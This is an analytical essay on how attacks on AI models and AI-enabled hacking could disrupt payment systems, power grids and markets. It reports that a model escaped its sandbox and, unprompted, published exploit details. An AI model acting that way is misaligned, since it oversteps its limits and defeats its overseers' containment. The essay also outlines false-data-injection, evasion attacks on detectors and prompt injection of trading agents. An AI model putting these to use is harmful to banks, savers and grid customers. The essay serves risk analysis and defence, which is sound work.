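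Operators have the least time to correct a model's mistake when the model controls equipment, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A detection model also acts as a controller when its alerts trigger action automatically. For example, if a bank blocks every payment that its fraud model flags, a false alarm stops a legitimate payment.

### Following a payment

Suppose a company in Madrid pays a €2 million invoice from a supplier in Munich. The company's bank first checks the payment for fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches, and many banks use machine learning for this. The bank may also use a model to forecast its incoming and outgoing payments, so that it has enough money available when it needs it.

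The next step is clearing, in which the banks exchange payment details and work out who owes what. Clearing systems often offset small payments against each other. If one bank owes another €50 million and is owed €45 million, only €5 million has to move. Large or urgent payments usually go through one at a time.

Settlement is the last step of a payment, when money moves between the banks' accounts at the central bank. The euro area's main settlement system is T2, run by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, T2 settled an average of €1.93 trillion a day in 2025, equivalent to the euro area's annual output about every eight working days. A related system, T2S, settles trades in shares and bonds by exchanging the securities and the money at the same time.

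T2 settles payments in the order they arrive if the paying bank has enough money, and otherwise queues them by priority. Because these rules are fixed, an attacker could not change the order of payments by deceiving a machine-learning model. The models are mostly used outside the settlement process, in the banks that send and receive payments and in the tools that detect faults and intruders. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), lists fraud detection, compliance, risk management, customer service and operational support among the uses of AI in payment systems and market infrastructure.

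Instant payments are more exposed to errors by these models because there is no time for a person to check each payment. TIPS, the instant-payment system in the same family as T2, handled about 2.7 million euro payments a day in 2025. If an attacker made banks' fraud models wrongly block 5% of them, about 137,000 payments a day would fail. At the average payment size, these would total about €110 million, a tiny amount compared with the sums in T2. The attack would cause customers and shops a lot of trouble but would not leave the banks short of money.

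### Three failures that reached markets

Three recent incidents show how trouble in financial infrastructure reaches markets, although none was an attack on an AI model. Two were technical faults, and the third was an ordinary criminal attack on a software company.

On 27 February 2025, T2 and T2S stopped working for most of the day. Part of their data-storage hardware and the mechanism meant to replace it failed at the same time, a combination the manufacturer called unprecedented. The ECB reports that staff first suspected a database fault. They made extra checks before moving to the backup site, and service resumed only after 6 p.m. An attacker who misled a fault-diagnosis model could cause a similar delay, even if the fault itself was accidental.

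A stopped payment can hold up others because banks use incoming money to make their own payments. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €100 million, B owes Bank C the same amount, and C owes it to Bank D. The same €100 million can settle all three debts within minutes. If A can't pay, B and C need money from somewhere else.

Banks can normally borrow from the central bank during the day by pledging securities as collateral. But with T2 and T2S both down, they struggled to move that collateral. An emergency channel stayed open for "very critical payments" (Business Day, 2025), but other payments had to wait. Some people in Greece and Austria received their salaries or pensions late, according to TimesLIVE (2025).

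Cruise and Cooper report that European share, currency and bond markets appeared to be working normally during the outage. European share trades usually settle two working days after the deal, so traders could keep agreeing prices while the system that completes their trades was down. But ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by the EU's markets regulator, notes that some money and securities were still missing the next day and that more trades failed to settle on time.

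T2 still exceeded its availability target for the year, reaching 99.8% against a target of 99.7%. The measure covers about 16 hours on each of 255 working days, so the missing 0.2% is roughly eight hours. Short interruptions adding up to eight hours over a year would hardly matter, but a single outage of that length delayed a day's payments, so an annual average is a poor guide to systemic risk. T2 has had shorter failures since then. In July 2026 a software update stopped it for about 40 minutes, according to Reuters' *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week* (2026).

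The Bank of England had a similar problem on 14 August 2023, when a technical fault interrupted its settlement system for several hours and delayed payments through CHAPS, which handles large bank transfers and many house purchases. Adrian and colleagues cite this fault and the 2025 outage as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Neither led to a bank failure or a lasting fall in prices.

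The third incident began on 31 January 2023, when criminals attacked part of ION, a company whose software helps brokers process trades in futures and other derivatives. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, and some had to process trades by hand. Brokers could not report their positions on time, so for several weeks the American futures regulator delayed its weekly report on who held which contracts. Traders lost a source of information, but the US Treasury said at the time that the attack did not pose a systemic risk.

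These cases suggest that financial infrastructure can lose an important service for hours, or a supplier for days, without a crisis. But they all happened in fairly calm markets, when a bank that receives €1 billion a few hours late can usually borrow until the money arrives.

Most serious technology failures in European finance do not involve an attacker. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, of which 10% were related to cybersecurity. These figures come from the first annual report on major incidents by the European Supervisory Authorities (2026), the EU's three financial regulators, as reproduced in nocash.ro's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026). One failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, so the figures do not show how many separate failures there were or how much damage they did.

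### How false measurements mislead a grid operator

Grid operators often forecast electricity demand a day ahead, using past demand, the calendar and the weather, to plan which power plants to run. In a hot city, for example, higher temperatures increase demand because people use more air conditioning.

Suppose demand in that city will reach 10,000 megawatts tomorrow, and each degree of heat adds 2%. An attacker who lowers the temperature forecast by three degrees would reduce the demand forecast by about 600 megawatts. If the operator keeps 800 megawatts in reserve, nobody loses power, though the operator may have to pay more for plants that can start quickly. An outage would require a larger error or another problem the same day, such as a plant breakdown. Operators can also correct the plan as they see actual demand.

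Once the day begins, operators need to know what is happening across the grid. Sensors measure voltages and power flows, but some readings are wrong, late or missing. State estimation combines the readings into the most likely picture of the whole grid and discards those that do not fit.

For instance, if one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two lines carry 60 and 40 away, the readings agree, ignoring small losses. If a faulty sensor reports 80 instead of 60, the sums no longer match and the software can reject the reading. But if the incoming reading also rises to 120, the sums match again and the false readings look plausible.

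Liu, Ning and Reiter set out the general problem in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). In a simplified grid model, the measurements z depend on the state of the grid x through

z = Hx + e

where H describes how the grid is connected and e is ordinary measurement error. The software calculates an estimate x̂ and checks the difference between the real measurements and those it would expect, z − Hx̂. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, the estimate moves by c and the check gives the same result as before:

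(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack is difficult because the attacker must know how the grid is connected and control enough sensor readings to make them agree. State estimation traditionally uses statistical calculation rather than machine learning, so the attack does not in itself target an AI model. But researchers have proposed machine-learning detectors to catch false readings that pass the older check, and an attacker can try to deceive those too.

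Losing this picture can contribute to a blackout. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines failed in Ohio, in a blackout that did not involve an attack. A regional operator's state estimator was not working properly that afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on. A software bug had also silenced the alarms at the local utility. Staff therefore did not realise how serious the situation was until it was too late to contain it.

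### Experiments on grid models

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) tested attacks on demand forecasts in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker did not know the forecasting model or the layout of the grid, but could push the demand forecast up or down by altering the temperature forecasts that a utility receives from an online weather service. In simulations, the false demand forecasts raised the cost of running the grid and could force the operator to cut off some customers. Many experiments assume less realistic access than this one, in which the attacker only needs to tamper with data from outside the utility. A utility could make the attack harder by comparing forecasts from several weather services.

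In *Evasion Attacks with Adversarial Deep Learning Against Power System State Estimation*, Sayghe, Zhao and Konstantinou (2020) trained a neural network to detect false measurements in a simulated power grid with 14 connection points, using demand data from New York's grid operator. They then adjusted the false measurements with two methods that use the network's internal calculations, which made the detector much less accurate. To carry out this white-box attack, a real attacker would need to know the network's internals and control measurements.

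Altered sensor readings that deceive a neural network may break the laws of physics, and a simpler check might then catch them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *ConAML* by studying an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors and whose altered readings had to obey the physical relations between measurements. In simulations of a power grid and a water-treatment system, the attacks still made the detectors significantly less accurate. This is stronger evidence that the weakness is real, although the attacker still needed access to the measurement system.

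These experiments are several years old, and none took place on a working grid or attacked a model that controlled equipment. The more recent tests by Zhang and colleagues included electricity data, but they measured forecasting errors, not what an operator would do with a bad forecast. A national grid has thousands of connection points, several sources of information and staff who may notice that something is wrong. A successful attack on a model in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could cause a blackout.

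### What can stop an error from becoming an outage

Power grids have protection that does not depend on the forecasting or estimation model. Devices called relays disconnect a line when its current is dangerously high, usually by applying fixed rules to nearby measurements. If a model led an operator to send too much power down a line, the relay would disconnect it before the heat destroyed it.

Disconnecting a line protects the equipment but not necessarily the customers, because the line's power moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect as well. This happened in 2003. Operators try to prevent it by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power plant, but false information about the grid could lead them to break that rule without knowing it.

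Manual control can shorten an outage. In December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The attackers had not targeted an AI model, but manual control should also work after a model failure, as long as the utility still has enough trained people and switches they can operate by hand.

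Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017, malware reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, a separate set of controllers meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks. An error by the attackers seems to have triggered a safe shutdown. A safety system that shares a network with the equipment it protects is therefore less independent than it looks.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. If an attacker's input causes an AI model to make a mistake, a second copy of the model would make the same mistake. A backup also helps only if staff are willing to switch to it quickly. The 2025 TARGET outage happened even though the failed hardware had several backups and the ECB had recently overhauled its crisis management, according to TimesLIVE.

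### From infrastructure failure to financial loss

Infrastructure failures disrupt finance most directly by cutting power or communications. Banks' data centres usually have generators, but shops' card terminals and customers' phones often do not. When most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, many people could pay only in cash. The European figures for major incidents rose that month, and nocash.ro lists the blackout among the causes. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Most customers had power again by the next morning, so the outage did not show how long banks' generators and fuel would last.

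A telecoms failure can stop payments even when the power supply is working. In July 2022, a faulty network update at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, interrupted debit-card payments across the country because Interac, which runs the debit network, depended on Rogers. A bank with two data centres could also have its payments interrupted if both centres used the same telecoms provider.

Attacks could also cause financial losses through energy prices, though more slowly. An electricity supplier that promises its customers a fixed price may have to buy power at the market price. If it needs 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, it pays $30,000 when the price is $30 per megawatt-hour and $9 million when the price is $9,000. The Texas price stayed at $9,000 for days during a winter storm in February 2021, and Brazos Electric, a large power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy after receiving a bill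 of about $2 billion. A successful attack on demand forecasts might also raise prices, but it would have to cause a severe shortage to produce losses close to these.

Insurers could also lose heavily. *Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which a cyberattack damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power. In the mildest version, the estimated cost to the economy is $243 billion and insurance claims total $21 billion. Insurers would pay less than a tenth of the total, and most of the loss would fall on households and companies, some of which would then struggle to repay their banks. The scenario is not a forecast, and the attack does not depend on deceiving an AI model.

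Loss of confidence is the hardest path to predict. In May 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which emptied many filling stations faster than the shutdown alone would have. Depositors could react to a long payment failure in the same way, by withdrawing cash from sound banks. But there was no sign of a bank run after the TARGET outage, so a failure would probably have to last longer, or come at a worse time, to frighten depositors. Adrian and colleagues also warn that cyber incidents can spread between finance and the rest of the economy, because both rely on the same digital infrastructure.

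### Official advice on human control and safe failure

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It advises operators to consider first whether they need AI, since an older technology may do the job with less risk. If they use AI, the guidance advises them to limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

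For safe failure, CISA recommends that operators:

- set limits on the AI's performance and safety, and return to ordinary automation or manual control when it crosses them;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include its failure in their emergency procedures;
- train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage sensor;
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network;
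- require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

The advice about connections is especially useful against attacks. If a maintenance model can only receive data, an attacker who takes it over can give engineers bad recommendations but can't use it to send commands to a turbine. The separate sensors matter because the model is still vulnerable to false sensor data.

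Human approval is harder to apply when equipment has to react in a fraction of a second. CISA suggests safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene, but it does not specify how much time that person needs. An operator who receives hundreds of alarms may approve whatever the model suggests. The agencies recognise this danger and recommend keeping false alarms rare and explaining what triggered each alarm. They also say it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

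A machine can often fail safely by stopping, but stopping a payment system is itself the harm that its operator wants to avoid. If a bank suspects that someone is evading its fraud model, it can block payments and leave honest customers unable to pay, or let payments through and accept more fraud. Falling back on simpler rules, such as allowing small payments to people the customer has paid before, would let the bank keep essential payments moving while staff investigate.

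## Attacks on AI compared with attacks carried out by AI

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine and those who locked ION's files broke into ordinary computers and did not need to deceive an AI model. Most official warnings from 2026 are about attacks like these, which AI could make faster and cheaper, rather than attacks on banks' own AI.

There are several likely reasons. Every bank runs software with undiscovered flaws, whether or not it uses AI, while few let AI agents act without a person's approval. Criminals regularly break into financial firms, but most evidence about attacks on financial models comes from experiments. Supervisors also have long-established rules and tests for cyberattacks, so they can address more capable attackers through work they already do. The timing is largely due to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that proved unusually good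 at finding software flaws. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury warned that the most advanced models might already be better than skilled practitioners at some kinds of hacking, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

### Familiar attacks at greater speed

In their IMF staff note of June 2026, Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger is how quickly and widely attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws in software that many firms share, such as operating systems, cloud services and open-source components, rather than new kinds of attack. Finding a serious flaw used to take scarce experts a long time, and using it against many firms at once took coordination. If AI removes those limits, one flaw could lead to break-ins at dozens of banks within days. AI can also analyse old or specialised programming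 languages that few human attackers know, though Adrian and colleagues accept that it is less effective against software written for a single firm.

The note cites figures from CrowdStrike, the security company behind the outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. Adrian and colleagues describe the 29 minutes as a 65% reduction in a year, but CrowdStrike had put the 2024 average at 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40%. The 65% is probably the increase in speed (48 / 29 = 1.66).

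CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks and mainly sees attacks on its own customers. Its count of attackers who use AI also depends on its ability to recognise them, which may have improved over the year.

A chart in the note, based on data from Zerodayclock.com, shows that the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. Some of that fall may be an artefact. The data can't yet include a flaw disclosed in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028, so recent averages may rise as later attacks are recorded. Neither set of figures shows how much of the change is due to AI.

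### What the Mythos tests measured

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability. Adrian and colleagues collect the main test results, most of which come from Anthropic itself:

| Result | Measured by |
|---|---|
| Solved every task in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises | Anthropic |
| Scored 84% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, against 15.2% for the best earlier model | Anthropic |
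| Found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser | Anthropic |
| Succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises | UK AI Security Institute |
| Completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the first model to do so | UK AI Security Institute |

The institute's results deserve more weight because it is a government body that does not sell the model. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the 32-step attack. Models released at the end of 2025 completed only 34% of it on average, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

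Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other developers' models should acquire it too. OpenAI announced competing cybersecurity models soon afterwards. Partly for this reason, officials treated Mythos as a sign of a wider change.

The simulated attack is weaker evidence about a defended bank. The researchers built a network with a complete route to the end, whereas a bank may have blocked one of the steps. The result counts completed steps, so it doesn't measure whether a bank's security staff would have noticed the intruder and cut off its access. An intruder that controls a company's network may also still be unable to move its money, because a payment may need a second person's approval or go through software that no outsider has seen.

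Similar caution applies to the list of flaws. A serious flaw in a browser or an operating system puts a bank at risk only if the bank uses the affected version and an attacker can reach it. Nobody has published a test in which Mythos took control of a working bank's systems.

### What the official warnings claim

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted in June and published on 7 July, states that the most advanced models increase the probability and severity of cyber incidents with systemic impact. The ESRB considers it likely that malicious actors will eventually obtain such models and that attackers will gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. The warning states that widespread disruption and a loss of confidence "could" follow, but gives no probabilities. The ESRB's board also raised its assessment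 of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release (2026), but these ratings are judgements and can't be converted into probabilities.

The accompanying analysis acknowledges that there are limited data on how these models perform in the real world. It also describes three scenarios, "without any implied likelihood":

- Criminals attack smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. One bank fails and several crypto companies go bankrupt, while worried customers move their money to larger banks.
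- Foreign intelligence services gain lasting access to large banks and financial authorities. They steal information for years, but the financial system keeps working.
- A hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems, spreads false information to frighten the public and leaks its AI model to other attackers. The damage is systemic.

For the third scenario to occur, attackers with a capable model must also gain access to several well-protected systems, the backup arrangements must fail, and defenders must lack a comparable model.

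The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote in August to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. Some news reports, including *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026), presented the letter as ranking AI-driven cyberattacks above every other financial danger. The FSB (2026) press release seems to rank cyber risk first only among the dangers of AI, because the phrase "most immediate concern" appears in a paragraph about advanced AI, after separate warnings about government debt, private lending and high share prices.

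The letter is also cautious about likelihood. According to the FSB's summary, it warns only that advanced AI might let attackers work faster, more widely and more cheaply. Bailey also told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many of them, which is planning advice rather than a forecast. In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin (2026) compares this with the worst-case scenario in the UK government's National Risk Register, which is not a forecast either. In that scenario, attackers overwrite financial data, recovery could take years and people rush to withdraw their money.

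The ECB issued its warning in November in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which includes Jonas Wendelborn's chapter *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. The ECB's figures for past incidents are less alarming than the other warnings. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these had little impact. About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers. But Mythos appeared only in April 2026, so data from most of this period provide little evidence about attackers with models of that quality.

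The ECB considers banks' cybersecurity generally good, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. But *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of banks and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters of them. Attackers may not be able to exploit every deficiency, but weaknesses this common make it harder to assume that most banks could cope with a sudden rise in attacks.

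### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The ESRB's case that attackers will gain first depends on timing. Once a flaw becomes public, attackers start working on a way to use it, while banks test and install the repair, called a patch. The flaw is dangerous for

exposed days = days to install the patch − days to build an attack

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose a bank needs 14 days to install a patch and attackers need 21 days to build an attack. The bank finishes first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the flaw remains exposed for 13 days. With 20 serious flaws a year, the bank would have 260 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. If AI also doubled the number of flaws that people found, the total would be 520.

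If the bank also used AI and cut the time it takes to fix a flaw from 14 days to three, the 40 flaws would produce only 80 days of exposure. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the outcome depends on how quickly defenders adapt as well as on what attackers can do.

According to the ESRB, the most advanced models can reportedly build an attack on a known flaw in less than a day. Banks can't simply patch the flaw that quickly. Many depend on a supplier to write the patch, and they have to test it before installing it because it may stop other software from working. A bank that skips the tests could cause an outage like the one caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update.

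There is also evidence that AI helps defenders. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than a million automated tests had missed. Once developers repair such flaws, attackers can't use them against anyone who installs the patch. Anthropic gave 12 founding partners access to Mythos for this work, with $100 million in usage credits for the project.

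Martin reports that Microsoft and other companies have since issued more patches, and that by 1 September nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because attackers may have lacked access to the best models or may have used some flaws unnoticed.

There is less evidence from inside banks. Adrian and colleagues list five uses of AI in defence: spotting unusual behaviour, detecting fraud and stolen accounts, sorting alerts during an attack, finding flaws in a bank's own code, and reporting on risk. They don't measure how much any of these reduces losses, and they expect uneven benefits because the tools need good data and careful integration.

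Most of the official bodies expect attackers to benefit first. The ESRB thinks defenders will probably gain more in the long run, as they have with earlier technologies, but Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, says the balance "remains uncertain". That is the safer conclusion because the ESRB's prediction relies mainly on an argument about speed and cost, and there is little evidence so far from real attacks.

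### Why patching is not enough for a model

Attacks on models deserve separate attention because better cybersecurity would not stop all of them. A software patch removes a known fault for everyone who installs it. But a model that an attacker can deceive may have no faulty code to patch, because the weakness lies in what the model learned. Retraining may only reduce that weakness, as it did for Nehemya and colleagues' trading model.

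A deceived model may also appear to work normally, whereas ransomware is hard to miss. Even if a bank has installed every patch and has no intruder in its network, a fraudster can find a pattern of payments that its fraud model scores as legitimate. The model still responds on time, so the bank's security staff have no reason to investigate.

Recovery also differs. The FSB wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines after an attack. A bank that did this would get its payment software back, but it would also reinstall the same fraud model, and the same pattern of payments would still get past it.

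Official figures on incidents may therefore miss attacks on models. The ECB's figures cover major cyber incidents that banks recognised as such, and a bank whose model has been deceived might record the result as ordinary fraud or a bad trade. The small number of malicious incidents is reasonable evidence that break-ins have not yet done much damage, but it doesn't measure how often attackers deceive models.

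Attacks on models are still not the greater danger today. An attacker who can take control of a bank's payment computers has little need to deceive its fraud model, and controlling the computers would usually give a more predictable result. Many break-ins at financial firms have also been documented, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a deceived model causing a crash. Supervisors with limited staff can reasonably give ordinary break-ins priority, as long as they don't assume that stopping them would also protect the models.

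### Where the two kinds of attack meet

Easier break-ins would also make some attacks on models easier, because several of the most damaging attacks in experiments required access that outsiders don't normally have. Nehemya and colleagues' attack needed control of a data feed, and Yan and colleagues caused their largest loss by falsifying a trading agent's record of its holdings. If AI helps an attacker get that access, the break-in is an AI-enabled attack and what follows is an attack on an AI system. An intruder might alter a model's inputs rather than steal money, because a theft is more likely to start an investigation.

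An attack on an AI agent can also become an attack carried out by AI if the agent can use a bank's systems. Adrian and colleagues report CrowdStrike's finding that the great majority of the intrusions it detected involved no malicious software, because the intruders used authorised accounts and trusted systems. Similarly, an attacker who uses prompt injection to control an agent with permission to read emails and prepare payments can use those permissions without stealing a password.

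An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker. In one test, Mythos got out of its isolated environment and reached the internet, then, without being told to, published details of how to exploit a flaw. A bank can limit the damage by giving each agent only the permissions it needs. But to do that it has to know which agents it has, and the ESRB warns that banks find it hard to keep track of where they use AI, including internal agents.

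AI used for cyber defence can itself become a target. If attackers make an intrusion look like normal activity, the defensive model may ignore it. If they make normal activity look like an intrusion, a system that automatically disconnects suspicious computers could interrupt a bank's own payments. The ESRB describes a related dilemma that arises even when the model works properly. Waiting for a person to respond gives an intruder more time, but an immediate automatic response risks stopping a service. The danger of deliberate false alarms is inferred from how such systems work, not from a known attack on a bank.

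AI suppliers are attractive targets because someone who broke into one could steal a powerful model and use it to attack banks, or alter a model that banks already use. The ESRB lists theft and leaks among the ways malicious actors could obtain the most capable models. The Hugging Face breach showed that an AI-enabled attack on such a company is possible.

A small bank may be safer with a large AI provider than on its own. CNA reports that, according to the ECB, large providers often have early access to the best models for cybersecurity and the expertise to use them. But a bank that rents both its fraud model and its cyber defence from the same company could lose both in one attack.

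## Who is responsible for the harm, and what researchers should publish

When a bank decides how much to spend on protecting its models, it mainly considers what an attack would cost the bank itself. But much of the damage may fall on other banks, savers and people waiting for a payment, who had no say in the decision.

### Why a firm may spend too little on security

Suppose a bank's fraud model has a 2% chance each year of a serious attack, which would cost the bank €50 million and everyone else €150 million. Better security would cost €1.5 million a year and cut the chance to 1%.

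| Whose losses count | Expected saving each year | Cost each year | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's only | 1% × €50 million = €0.5 million | €1.5 million | No |
| Everyone's | 1% × €200 million = €2 million | €1.5 million | Yes |

The protection is worth more to society than it costs, but the bank has no financial reason to buy it. The bank would have one only if it had to pay more than €100 million of other people's losses after an attack.

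Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019), in *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk*, give four reasons why financial firms may protect themselves less than society would want:

- An attack on one firm can make people lose confidence in others, and the first firm doesn't pay for that.
- The price of popular software does not include the danger that arises when many firms use it.
- Each firm expects outside experts to help after an attack, but those experts can't help everyone at once.
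- Firms may hide what they learn from an attack to protect their reputation, so others stay vulnerable.

The argument concerns cyberattacks in general, but it applies at least as well to attacks on models. In experiments by Nehemya and colleagues, adversarial retraining removed about half of a trading model's advantage over guessing. A firm that accepted this would lose profits, while every investor would benefit from a lower risk of a crash. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that firms would accept less accurate forecasts to prevent an attack that seems unlikely. They also point out that a company whose shares are attacked usually cannot control the models involved, because those belong to investment firms.

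However, firms already have strong commercial reasons to protect themselves, as Kashyap and Wetherilt accept. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit more than 300,000 computers but spared firms that had installed the latest Windows updates. Security spending can also push losses onto others. If one bank makes its fraud model harder to deceive, a thief may try another bank, so the first bank might spend more than is best for society. The case for intervention is strongest where firms share a model or a supplier, because repairing a shared weakness protects everyone who uses it.

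Economists would normally tax an activity that imposes costs on others, but Kashyap and Wetherilt see no obvious way to tax software for being popular. They suggest stress tests, in which firms show how they would cope with an imagined crisis. If the test assumed that the most widely used product had failed, firms with no alternative would have to find one.

### Who should pay when an attacker deceives a trading agent

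Making firms pay for harm would give them a reason to prevent it, but it is often unclear who should pay. For example, an investor's AI agent might read a false report that a company is bankrupt and sell her shares at a loss of $5,000 before the company denies it.

The attacker is most clearly to blame and has probably committed fraud or market manipulation. But investigators may never identify the attacker, and even a convicted attacker can rarely repay everyone who lost money. The man behind a fake press release about Emulex in 2000 made about $240,000 and went to prison, while investors lost more than $100 million.

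Brokers' contracts make customers bear the loss. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, customers assume all risk for their agents' trades. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares the terms of several American platforms and describes the same approach at each. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when an American broker fails, does not cover bad trades.

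There is a reasonable argument for holding customers responsible for their agents' losses. The customer chose the agent, decided how much money to give it and would have kept any profit. Robinhood also asks customers to approve each trade unless they change that setting, according to Finder. If somebody else always covered the losses, customers would have less reason to be careful. Yet Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring their agents while warning that agents' trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It is hard to blame customers for failing to stop a trade when they may have had no chance to do so.

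The broker can't check every news story, but it can limit order sizes and decide which agents to admit. Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as clients, and plans a separate connection that would let agents look up balances but not move money (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, told customers that giving outside agents access to their accounts involves a "liability transfer".

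A broker's contract may not settle who is responsible for the harm, because brokers also have legal duties. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, have stated that these duties do not change when a firm uses generative AI to recommend investments. But when a customer connects an outside agent, the broker may only be carrying out orders, not recommending investments. US Congress members Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues wrote to the SEC to ask whether a customer's use of such an agent reduces the broker's duties.

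They also asked what liability AI developers have. A developer can correct a weakness for all its customers at once. If a false story made 100,000 agents lose $500 each, few customers would sue over $500, but a developer that had to pay the full $50 million would have a strong reason to prevent the losses. However, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer uses it to trade, and no model can tell from the text alone whether a well-written story is true. If an agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, it has a fault that its developer should try to prevent, but even a careful person might believe a convincing lie.

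Cecchetti and colleagues want AI providers and users to bear an appropriate share of the risk. They also warn that an adverse court ruling could disable an AI provider that many firms rely on. Unlimited liability for developers might therefore cause the kind of disruption that lawmakers want to avoid.

A data supplier's responsibility depends on what it promised and how the error arose. A firm that pays for a price feed can reasonably expect the supplier to protect the feed and report a break-in quickly. When hackers hijack a news agency's account, as they did the AP's in 2013, the agency is also a victim. If news services had to cover the losses from every trade based on a false report, they might publish more slowly or stop letting programs use their reports.

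A sensible way to start assigning responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. That would often be the broker if the order was implausibly large, the developer if the attack used a known form of prompt injection, and the customer if she had turned off approvals and given the agent control of all her savings.

### Whether to publish an attack without a defence

Although Hofweber and colleagues found none of the known defences reassuring, they described how an attacker might crash a market, leaving out a detailed implementation. They believe investors and regulators badly underestimate the danger.

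Publishing the warning may provide some protection, because the attack would depend partly on investors not suspecting it. Most of the technical ideas were already public, and the paper mainly connects them. Hofweber and colleagues think the attack would require a well-trained team and possibly a lot of money. A hostile state with both could probably have thought of the attack without them.

This argument for publication is weaker for attacks on a single company's shares, which they expect to be easier and to tempt more people. Less capable attackers are more likely to learn something from a published outline. Better AI models may also make it easier to turn an outline into a working attack, while firms still have no reliable defence.

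Software security researchers usually publish flaws through coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the vendor, allow time for a patch and then publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. The delay gives the vendor a chance to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring it.

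Giving a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it can work for some attacks on AI. A researcher who finds a way to inject instructions into one company's trading agent can report it to that company. But Hofweber and colleagues describe a weakness that many firms' private models may share. There is no single vendor to tell, and nobody knows how to write the patch, so after 90 days the researcher might still have to decide whether to publish an unfixed flaw.

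Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of discovering the idea by themselves. The chance that they will discover it within ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to work on defences, and few people will work on a danger they have never heard of.

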